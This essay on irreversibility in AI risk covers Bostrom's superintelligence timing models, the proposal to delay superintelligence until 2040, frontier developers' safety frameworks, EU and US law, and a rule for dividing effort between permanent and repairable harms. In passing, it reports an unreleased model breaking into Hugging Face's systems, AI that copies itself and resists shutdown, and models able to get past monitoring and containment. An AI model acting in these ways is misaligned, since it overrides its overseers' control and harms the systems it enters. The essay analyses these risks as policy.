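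Some readers suggested preserving the brains of people who die during the delay, in the hope that later technology could revive them. Their deaths would then be repairable harms. Bostrom replied that there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current methods already preserve enough for revival, but that hardly anyone uses them. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so a planner should still count these deaths as irreversible.

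### What a count of life-years leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. The choice is surprising because Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a small cut in existential risk could justify millions of years of delay. Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers will remember the case for speed, but if anyone attacks it, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

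Bostrom states this limit in both the introduction and the conclusion. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately. But in the conclusion he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this applies only if future people do not count. A surgeon who fails kills one patient, whereas a failed launch would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Häggström is right that a reader could easily miss this.

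The models also leave out much of what living people want. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people may want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue after them, or may simply want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help people understand the world. He postponed discussing the wish for humanity to continue until his analysis of existential risk, which he has not yet written.

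That wish could change the answer even if it is weak. One reader reworked Bostrom's first timing model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Average life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. The same sacrifice delays every launch in Bostrom's first table by at least four years.

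It is hard to know how many people would make this sacrifice. Another reader argued that people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or plan their families. But those choices mostly affect how well later generations live, and someone who does little to make them richer may still care a great deal that they exist.

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030. Bostrom told Kulveit that analysing the trade-offs can be useful whoever makes the decision. That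 is true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because a launch could raise everyone's life expectancy and still wrong the people who refused the risk.

The models also include only two outcomes of a launch, a long and healthy life or immediate death. If AI obeyed its owners and they used it to hold power forever, people might live for 1,400 years under a regime they could never remove, and living longer would make the harm worse.

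### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The proposal's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who worked together on the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look*, they think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it altogether.

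They want all the major powers to agree not to race, and to slow down in a way that the United States and China can verify. Companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and publish everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Larsen told Axios that the change should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than one year.

Their main reason is that society needs time to prepare. They worry about losing control of AI, power concentrating in a few companies and countries, mass unemployment, and governments having too little time to make policy. Several of these harms would not appear in Bostrom's models, because people who lose their jobs or their political influence may live just as long.

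If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, waiting until 2040 means about 620 million deaths in the meantime, though superintelligence could not have prevented all of them. That is a very great loss, but someone using Bostrom's approach could still support the delay for the sake of people alive today if they believed that the risk starts at 50 per cent and that research cuts it by 10 per cent a year. On those figures, the best wait in his first timing model is 9.4 years, even with his exaggerated death rate.

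The two plans differ more over when to go slowly. Bostrom would save the delay for the end, when he expects each month of research to improve safety most. The AI Futures Project would spread it throughout development, which would give institutions longer to adapt and researchers time to study each generation of systems before the next arrived. But governments would have to enforce the slowdown for many years, which increases the risk that someone cheats or that the enforcement system outlasts its purpose. A short pause at the end avoids much of that, but only if companies in a close race are willing to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing.

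### Where the two moral views part

Deaths during the delay and deaths in a failed launch are permanent on both the person-affecting and the impersonal view. The two views differ only about the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared two deals that isolate this difference. In the first, a launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise everyone gets a very long life. In the second, the launch is certain to kill a random 20 per cent of people, and the rest get the long life. Each person alive today has the same chance of surviving either way, and the deals are equal in Bostrom's models. On an impersonal view, the first is far worse because only it can end humanity. Bostrom answered that the deals may differ morally in other ways, such as the difference between deliberately killing people and allowing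 a risky technology to go ahead. Such differences would count against the second deal, but they wouldn't change how much humanity could lose in the first.

The same difference appears if we ask how much safer a ten-year delay has to make the launch to be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all 620 million deaths during the delay. On a person-affecting view, a failed launch kills eight billion people, so the delay has to cut the risk by 620 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 7.8 percentage points. On an impersonal view, a failed launch also prevents all later lives. With Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10¹⁶ lives still to come, a cut of about six millionths of a percentage point would be enough.

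Thorstad's objection to that estimate narrows the gap. If humanity could expect to survive only another four centuries, with eight billion people living for 80 years each, extinction would prevent about 40 billion lives. The delay would then have to cut the risk by about 1.3 percentage points, still much less than 7.8.

But the impersonal view does not always favour a long delay. Other dangers could destroy humanity while it waits, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented them. As *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues, delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

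We can use the same formula for both views by changing the background hazard. On a person-affecting view, the hazard is the yearly death rate, because people may lose their own lives while they wait. On an impersonal view, the hazard is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, because almost all of what may be lost is humanity's future. The table uses a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, and assumes that a successful launch would end the other threats to humanity.

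| View | Background hazard per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Person-affecting, with the actual death rate | 0.8% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| Impersonal, with low risk from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Impersonal, with high risk from other causes | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

If other causes are unlikely to end humanity, then on the impersonal view the wait should be much longer. At 62 million deaths a year, waiting 29 years instead of 11 would mean about 1.1 billion more deaths before the launch. But if engineered pathogens and other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, the launch should come about three years sooner on the impersonal view than on a view that counts only the lives of people alive today, at their actual death rate.

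## How do AI developers and laws use irreversibility to rank risks?

Companies and governments usually choose which risks to work on by writing rules, and rarely by calculating the expected loss of life. Several of these rules mention irreversible harm. Some developers give a risk their closest attention only if the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. EU law mostly treats irreversibility as one of several factors. In older environmental law, it triggers a duty, such as publishing a report, or helps to justify a court order. The same harm can therefore be a priority under one rule and not count under another.

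### An entry condition at OpenAI and Meta

In February 2025, Meta adopted a safety framework for its most advanced AI. Meta (2025) prioritized a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible at the same scale or cost with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used almost the same wording, with a footnote crediting Meta. It added a fifth requirement, that the risk be measurable, and a risk must meet all five.

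When OpenAI decides to track a risk, it sets capability thresholds for that risk and promises not to release a model that crosses one until safeguards are in place. In 2025 it tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

A harm passes the last test if people feel it immediately, or if it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it. Only the second of these has anything to do with permanence. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars in a day would pass even if the victims restored every machine within a month. The "or" therefore lets in three of the four possible combinations:

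| | People feel the harm at once | The harm builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A remedy is feasible | Passes: a huge cyberattack on systems that engineers can restore | Fails: a decline in trust that better fact-checking could reverse |
| No remedy is feasible | Passes: an engineered pandemic | Passes: a gradual and permanent loss of control over AI |

The test is reasonable because people have no time to respond to a sudden harm and no way to repair an irremediable one, so work on both has to happen beforehand. A slow, repairable harm leaves time to notice and fix it, but people do not always use that time. Lead pollution from petrol built up slowly and had a known remedy, yet it took 98 years to end sales of leaded petrol for cars. The test also ignores the losses people suffer before a harm is repaired, which can be enormous if a slow harm affects everyone.

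### Risks that the tests left out

OpenAI tracked persuasion, the use of AI to change people's beliefs, in the first version of its framework but dropped the category in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead address persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations after release.

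OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria but did not say which one it failed. The reason may have been size, because OpenAI referred to its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Speed and repairability could also explain the decision if propaganda works slowly and people can change their minds back. Whether the harm can be repaired depends on how far we follow the consequences. For example, if propaganda helps elect a government that abolishes elections, changing voters' minds later will not bring the elections back.

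Permanent harm is not enough to put a risk on OpenAI's main list. A nuclear attack is sudden and irremediable, but OpenAI moved nuclear risks to a second list, for research only. It explained that nobody can fully study them without classified information, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. AI that copies itself and resists shutdown is also on the research list, because OpenAI considers its own account of how this would cause harm too immature.

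AI self-improvement is the clearest case in which irreversibility helped a risk to qualify. OpenAI gave it its own category partly because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI's abilities is "potentially irremediable".

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only specific, named dangers that meet every test. This objection is strongest for permanent harms, because the largest of them have never happened and so are the hardest to measure in advance. A developer that insists on measurement will tend to leave them out. But a company can't stop at a threshold if it can't tell when it has reached it. Meta also defended its criteria as a way to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading effort across many theoretical ones. OpenAI's research list is a reasonable compromise, since risks on it can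 move up later, but most of them have no threshold that would stop a release in the meantime.

Once a risk is on OpenAI's main list, OpenAI no longer uses irreversibility to rank it. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High capability, and during development as well for Critical capability. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

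OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. OpenAI does not distinguish between rivals that publish their model's weights and rivals that run the model on their own computers. The exception makes most sense when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them. A rival that runs the model itself might later withdraw it, and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would then add to the danger.

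### What changed in 2026

Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, as announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework keeps all four criteria. It says that some catastrophic harms may not meet them, for example because they could "unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that Meta handles these harms through other safety processes.

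That explanation is stricter than the criterion itself. A gradual harm with no feasible remedy passes the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, but a reader of the new sentence could conclude that all gradual harms are excluded. The slow loss of human influence over governments that Kulveit and colleagues describe is one such harm.

Meta's other main change was to add loss of control over AI, which it defines as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off powerful AI systems and have no feasible way to recover that ability. Irreversibility is part of the definition. Meta looks for two earlier failures that lead to this permanent loss, rather than testing for the loss itself. In one, developers can no longer judge a model's safety before release, and in the other, they can no longer monitor what it does afterwards. Developers could still correct either failure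 if they caught it in time. This approach is practical because nobody can measure the permanent loss directly.

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. One unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

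On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level in any category.

Stopping a repairable harm can protect the defences against permanent ones. OpenAI stopped for cybersecurity, which is probably the category, of the three it tracks, where victims can repair the most damage. Ranking risks only by permanence might not have led to that decision. But OpenAI notes that a model able to get past the company's monitoring and containment could also undermine its ability to track every other risk.

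### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a comparable entry test in its 2025 framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took precautions.

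A slow harm is easier to add to a framework that has no entry test. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. OpenAI had dropped a similar category five months earlier.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, how likely it is, and how many people it would affect. This guidance is for responding to requests and does not rank the company's own safety work.

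### One factor among several in EU law

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. The European Commission can add a use to the list if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. When deciding, the Commission must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the system's results, along with other factors such as the scale of the harm and how dependent people are on the outcome.

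Under the Act, a result that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. If software rejects an applicant because of her race, the Act treats the result as hard to reverse even if the employer could interview her the next day. Since the Commission can only consider uses that threaten health, safety or rights, the reversibility factor will nearly always favour adding a use. It strengthens the general case for regulation but does little to help the Commission distinguish between harmful uses.

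Reversibility matters more when a company wants to test a high-risk system on the public before selling it. Outside regulators' special test programmes, the company may do so only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The same reasoning applies to a small trial of a new technology, which is worthwhile only if the harm from the trial stays small.

The Act also uses irreversibility to set a reporting deadline. A company that learns of a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, must tell the authorities within two days. The limit is ten days for a death and usually 15 for other serious incidents. A week-long blackout that engineers can fix may not qualify for the two-day deadline, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. Two days is also very little time to find out whether a disruption is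 permanent. Death is permanent but has a longer deadline, so the Act does not rank these incidents by permanence alone. A more likely reason for the short deadline is that a failure in one network can quickly spread to others.

For general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, the Commission relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to look for other risks. The factors that count towards adding one include whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse, could develop faster than people can respond, or could set off a chain of further harms.

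The Code's test is easier to satisfy than OpenAI's because it covers lasting changes that people could reverse only with extraordinary effort, and a risk can qualify without being irreversible at all. If a company identifies a risk as systemic, it must analyse how the harm could occur and reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model.

The Code has already changed which risks OpenAI lists. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet its obligations in the EU and California. The new framework includes harmful manipulation, and its definition of systemic risk doesn't require a harm to be sudden or irremediable. The definition covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the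 earlier framework. When OpenAI decides whether to accept a remaining risk, it considers the scale and probability of the harm.

The law has made OpenAI document manipulation, a risk that the company's own criteria excluded, but the difference is smaller in practice. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so it still expects to deal with much of the risk once the model is in use.

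### Three older legal tests

The best-known use of irreversibility in environmental policy is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone who invokes it must show a threat but doesn't have to prove that the damage will occur.

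The principle removes one excuse for delay but does not require a ban, and it covers only measures that are worth their cost. Read literally, the "or" in "serious or irreversible damage" would also include trivial losses, such as the permanent loss of a small pond. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the meaning of that phrase among the questions the text leaves open, along with how plausible a threat has to be. Under Sunstein's principle, regulators would pay for the option of preventing an irreversible harm later, which at least suggests how to work out what a precaution is worth.

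The 1998 Wingspread statement, a stronger version of the precautionary principle, does not mention irreversibility. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew it up. It would require precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under that rule, a company would have to justify risking repairable harm as well as permanent harm.

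Some philosophers think people should give more weight to evidence of serious and irreversible harm than to evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm object that this would distort people's beliefs over time, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One answer, suggested by Stephen John's work, is that regulators and researchers can use different standards of evidence because regulators mainly want to avoid harm. A regulator could then restrict a chemical on weak evidence without pretending that the evidence is strong.

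The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Among other things, the statement must identify any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has met this requirement can go ahead even if the action is unwise.

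Courts also use the phrase to decide when an agency must complete its review. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. Some of the leases let the government forbid any disturbance of the surface, and the court held that selling these was not yet an irreversible commitment. It held that selling leases without that right was one, so the government had to complete a full statement first. The court drew this distinction based on whether the government could still refuse, even though no one had drilled under either kind of lease. On the same reasoning, an AI company makes its irreversible commitment when it publishes a model's weights, even if nobody has yet misused them.

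People who ask a US court for a preliminary injunction to stop an activity face a harder test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that they had to show that they would probably win the case, that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible, without an order, that the balance of hardships favoured them, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Navy won because the court thought its need for realistic training clearly outweighed the possible harm to the whales.

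In this setting, a harm is "irreparable" if a later award of money would not make up for it. Some harms that people can eventually repair therefore qualify, such as damage to a forest that would take decades to grow back. But the harm must also be likely, which excludes many of the worst risks. A judge applying this test might find a 10 per cent chance of extinction too improbable to justify an order, even though it would dominate almost any calculation of expected loss.

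### A proposal to sort harms by whether anyone can restore what was lost

*Beyond Remediation* (2026) proposes using irreversibility as the main criterion for deciding which kind of law should deal with a harm. The paper compares the EU AI Act with American, British and OECD approaches and concludes that they lack an explicit threshold for when safeguards are needed before a harm occurs, in addition to remedies afterward. Its proposed Systemic Irreversibility Baseline would add such a threshold to existing law.

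A harm counts as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what was damaged to working order within a period that matters for policy. It counts as systemic if it also damages trust or institutions across many settings and spreads faster than authorities can correct it. The proposal then sends each harm to one of four treatments:

| Harm | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A product causes harm that people can repair | Ordinary remedies, such as corrections and penalties |
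| A product causes irreversible harm to a limited number of people | Strict liability: the company pays even if it was not careless |
| A product causes irreversible harm throughout society | Safety features that the law requires in advance |
| AI displaces workers by doing what its makers intended | Economic policy to help people through the change |

For example, a chatbot's false accusation against one person might fall under strict liability, while large amounts of convincing misinformation would call for design rules. These could include labels that show where content came from, human oversight that others can trace, and steps that slow users down before they rely on an answer.

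It makes economic sense to treat local and systemic harms differently, because liability works only for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a product with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety. The economist Steven Shavell described this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. It applies to the largest irreversible harms because no company could afford to pay for them.

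The proposal is less useful for setting priorities. A government can use it to choose a legal tool, but it does not use probability to rank systemic harms. People may also disagree about the period that matters for policy, since a minister may think in terms of five years and a climate scientist in terms of two hundred. The last row of the table also sorts harms by their cause, so a town that never recovers from losing its main employer would get economic support because the AI worked as intended, even though the harm is irreversible.

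### Lost skills under three rules

Doctors may come to rely on AI so much that they become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

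If general-purpose models caused doctors throughout medicine to lose skills, hospitals could retrain their staff while experienced teachers remained. But if a whole generation of doctors never learned those skills, there might be nobody left to teach them.

| Rule | Teachers remain | Nobody is left to teach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 tests | Excluded, because the harm is slow and repairable | Probably still excluded, because it is hard to measure |
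| EU Code of Practice | Possible, but reversibility weakens the case | Possible, and irreversibility strengthens the case |
| Systemic Irreversibility Baseline | Ordinary remedies, such as corrections to the product | Safety features required in advance, or economic policy |

If a doctor misses a cancer and the patient dies, that harm is irreversible, even while there are still people who can teach the lost skills. But further deaths are avoidable if hospitals can retrain their doctors, and OpenAI's test depends on whether a remedy is feasible. Once nobody can teach the skills, the loss passes that test, but OpenAI also requires an evaluation of the model that closely tracks the potential for harm. Tests of the model's abilities would not reveal how much skill doctors lose, because that depends mainly on how hospitals use the model.

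Under the Code, a company could include the loss in either case if it judged that the effect on public health was large enough and came from the model's advanced capabilities. It could also reasonably decide that the main cause was how hospitals train their staff, and leave the loss out.

The result under the Baseline depends on what caused the loss. If a model gives confident answers that discourage doctors from thinking for themselves, regulators could treat this as a product fault and require the model to ask for the doctor's own diagnosis first. But if a hospital bought the model so that its doctors would no longer need the skill, the loss would be closer to displacement, and the proposal would leave it to policies such as paying hospitals to keep some doctors practicing without AI.

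## How should effort be divided between permanent and repairable harms?

OpenAI's tests and the EU's Code of Practice determine which harms a company has to study, but a planner with a fixed budget also has to decide how much to spend on each. A simple rule of funding work on permanent harms first, and work on repairable harms only with whatever is left, would waste money. Later tools may prevent some permanent harms even if nothing is spent on them now, and some repairable harms do a great deal of damage before anyone repairs them.

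### Deferral as a discount

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar want AI strategy researchers to concentrate on what people need to know soon. They recommend a strong default of assuming that a question about the later stages of AI can wait, unless there is a particular reason to think it can't. In an online comment on their article, Toby Ord replied that the argument works if researchers know which topics will receive a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answers. Since they usually don't know, he would value today's work on such topics less but would not rule it out.

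Ord's example is a topic with a 50 per cent chance of receiving more than a hundred times as much work later. If that happens, today's contribution will be worth less than 1 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. If it doesn't, perhaps because the leading AI company ignores the topic or because people need the answer sooner than expected, today's contribution keeps its full value. On average, it is worth about

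0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

of its original value. If the chance of later work is 90 per cent, the same sum gives 0.11, so the value falls roughly tenfold.

Halving the value of a project often doesn't change what someone should do because, as Ord points out, the best project on one topic is fairly often more than twice as good as the best project on another. If a government asks a lawyer to help draft a space treaty, she may do more good there than on an urgent question outside her expertise, even with a 50% chance that AI will make her work redundant. Cutting a project's value tenfold will change many more decisions, but an exceptional project can still be the best choice.

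### A rule for dividing a budget

Ord applies the same reasoning to the field's work as a whole. If two topics are equally important but AI has a 50 per cent chance of handling one of them later, he would put half as much work into that one, and at 90 per cent he would put in a tenth as much. This is more than the small hedge that Vaintrob and the others proposed for postponed questions.

We can turn this into a rule for permanent and repairable harms. Let *S* be the stakes of a harm, meaning the expected loss if nobody works on it now and no better tools arrive. The stakes already include how probable the harm is and how long it lasts, so permanence needs no separate bonus. Let *h* be the share of this loss that we expect later tools to prevent or repair. What remains for today's work is

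*R* = *S* × (1 − *h*)

Ord assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort brings the same extra benefit. Going from one researcher to two helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If people have already put *x* units of effort into a harm, one more unit is worth *R*/*x*. If this value is higher for one harm than another, the planner can do better by moving effort to the harm with the higher value. The best division makes *R*/*x* equal for every harm, so each harm gets effort in proportion to its remainder *R*.

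The table applies the rule to three harms, with invented numbers. An engineered pandemic could happen within a few years and do permanent damage, and better tools will probably come too late. An unfair division of outer space could also be permanent, but nobody has to decide on a division soon. Cyberattacks do damage that people can mostly repair.

| Harm | Stakes | Share that later tools handle | Remainder | Share of effort |
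|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 10 | 10% | 9 | 68% |
| Unfair division of space | 10 | 90% | 1 | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | 8 | 60% | 3.2 | 24% |

Cyberattacks get three times as much effort as the division of space, although their stakes are lower and most of their damage is repairable. The 40 per cent of the damage that is never repaired includes interim losses and patients' deaths. A planner who considered only the stakes would give 36 per cent of the effort to each permanent harm and 29 per cent to cyberattacks.

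The shares can change a great deal with the estimates. If the stakes of cyberattacks were 40 instead of 8, they would take about 62 per cent of the effort, and the pandemic's share would fall to 35 per cent. If later tools had only a 50 per cent chance of handling the division of space, that risk would take about 29 per cent of the effort, nearly four times its share in the table.

Small differences in *h* matter most when the planner is very confident in later tools. Raising *h* from 50 to 55 per cent cuts the remainder by a tenth, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent cuts it in half.

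The assumption of logarithmic returns matters too. The next table keeps the same remainders but changes how quickly extra effort becomes less useful.

| Effect of extra effort | Pandemic | Space | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the effort doubles the benefit | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| Each doubling brings the same benefit | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Each doubling halves the harm that remains | 52% | 17% | 31% |

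The planner should concentrate on the largest remainder if a large programme stays useful as it grows, and spread effort more evenly if the easy gains run out quickly. Some work fits neither pattern. For example, a $500 million mask factory would produce nothing if only $1 million had been spent on it, so a planner who can afford only a small part of it should find partners or spend the money on something else.

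The same effort also prevents a larger share of some harms than of others. If a year's work prevents twice as large a share of the harm from pandemics as from cyberattacks, the planner should double the pandemic's remainder before dividing the budget.

### Planning for futures without help

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but doubted that a discount was the best way to think about the problem. If AI does far more work on the division of space before anyone needs it, today's work will make almost no difference, so today's work matters mainly in futures where that help doesn't come. People should picture those futures and choose work that would be useful in them. For instance, a researcher might prepare a short draft treaty that diplomats could use without expert AI advice, instead of a long list of questions for an AI system to answer.

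He also asked how much influence people today have over futures in which AI does not help in time. He thinks these look considerably worse than futures in which it does, but a bad situation may offer either many chances to improve it or very few. In the example, the share of effort given to today's work on space rises from 8 to 14 per cent if that work is twice as effective in futures without AI help as the planner had assumed, and falls to 4 per cent if it is half as effective.

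People could also try to make later help more likely. If better AI tools for research and decision-making raised the share of losses handled later by one percentage point for each of the three harms, they would save 0.28 units, or 1% of the total stakes of 28. Ord agreed that this kind of work could be important.

The two still disagree about how confident anyone can be that later help will come. Cotton-Barratt thinks the chance can often be more than 90 per cent, because rapid progress will eventually make some useful work so easy that somebody will do it. He compares this to someone predicting, before the industrial revolution, that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Ord thinks few topics will reach 90 per cent, because researchers outside the AI companies may not get access to the best tools, and people may need answers early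 so that others have time to accept them. He also thinks AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

Ord's last reason fits the present evidence, since models have improved fastest on tasks whose answers people can check. The disagreement makes a large practical difference. In the example, the division of space gets 8 per cent of the effort if the figure is 90 per cent, but less than 1 per cent if it is 99 per cent.

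### When the planner is wrong about later tools

Suppose the planner gives the division of space 8 per cent of the effort because AI seems 90 per cent likely to handle it, when the evidence supports only 50 per cent. With logarithmic returns, this mistake does as much damage as losing 18 per cent of the whole budget. If the planner instead assumes 50 per cent and gives it 29 per cent of the effort, when the right figure was 90 per cent, the mistake does as much damage as losing 13 per cent of the budget.

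Trusting later tools too much is therefore the worse mistake here, but not by enough to justify ignoring those tools. A planner who finds 50 and 90 per cent equally plausible should use the average, 70 per cent. The division of space then gets about 20 per cent of the effort.

Planners can also misjudge how much of a harm people can repair. If they expect people to repair 60 per cent of the losses from cyberattacks but the true figure is 20 per cent, they devote 24 per cent of their effort to cyberattacks when they should devote 39 per cent. They can easily make this mistake if they count the computers that are restored but not the deaths that the attacks cause.

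Planners can correct the estimate for cyberattacks from experience, because each attack shows how long recovery takes and what the victims never get back. They can't learn from extinction after it happens, so they have to test the tools they would use to stop it before they need them. For example, a government that expects to have a vaccine within 100 days could hold an exercise in which laboratories, factories and clinics respond to an invented virus. If the exercise takes 300 days, the government should lower its estimate of *h* and spend more on prevention.

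### Work that has to start early

The rule sets each harm's share of the total effort but not when people should do the work. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), had already considered how the value of work depends on when it is done. He calls the main reason for waiting "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that another danger was more urgent or that ordinary AI research would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

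Other work is worth more when done early. A movement that is training the wrong kind of specialist loses less if it changes course soon. A person who learns a useful skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 45. Early work can also make more people and money available later. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work in later years, although growing too fast might change the movement's values or cause it to collapse. He thought work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same effort spent elsewhere.

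Some research also has to be done in sequence. If a defence against a permanent harm needs five consecutive steps of two years each, and the danger begins in ten years, work has to start now. Even unlimited money in the eighth year could not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

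Expertise has a similar effect. In a team of 12 people, the rule would assign eight to pandemics, three to cyberattacks and one to the division of space. One person can't solve the space problem, but can learn the law, get to know the diplomats and be ready to train others if AI doesn't help in time. Without that preparation, the team could not catch up by moving all 12 people to the problem in an emergency.

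In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later, so he suggested spending the first decade mainly on growth and direction. He has since argued for planning with a wide range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from then. By transformative AI he loosely means systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the speed of scientific and technological progress.

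Slow projects can still be worthwhile given this range. Ord estimates that a new book needs about five years to have a real effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If transformative AI would make the book worthless, that chance reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. A 60 per cent chance would reduce it by 60 per cent. METR's later finding that AI is probably already speeding up AI research gives some reason to use a higher figure than Ord did in March.

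Ord also worries that people who work on AI risk may be betting on an early date instead of just insuring against it, though he admits that nobody has a full picture of their work. If transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later, different companies and countries may lead, so plans that depend on today's leaders will be worth less. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at early dates has advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

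### How much a short timeline changes the division

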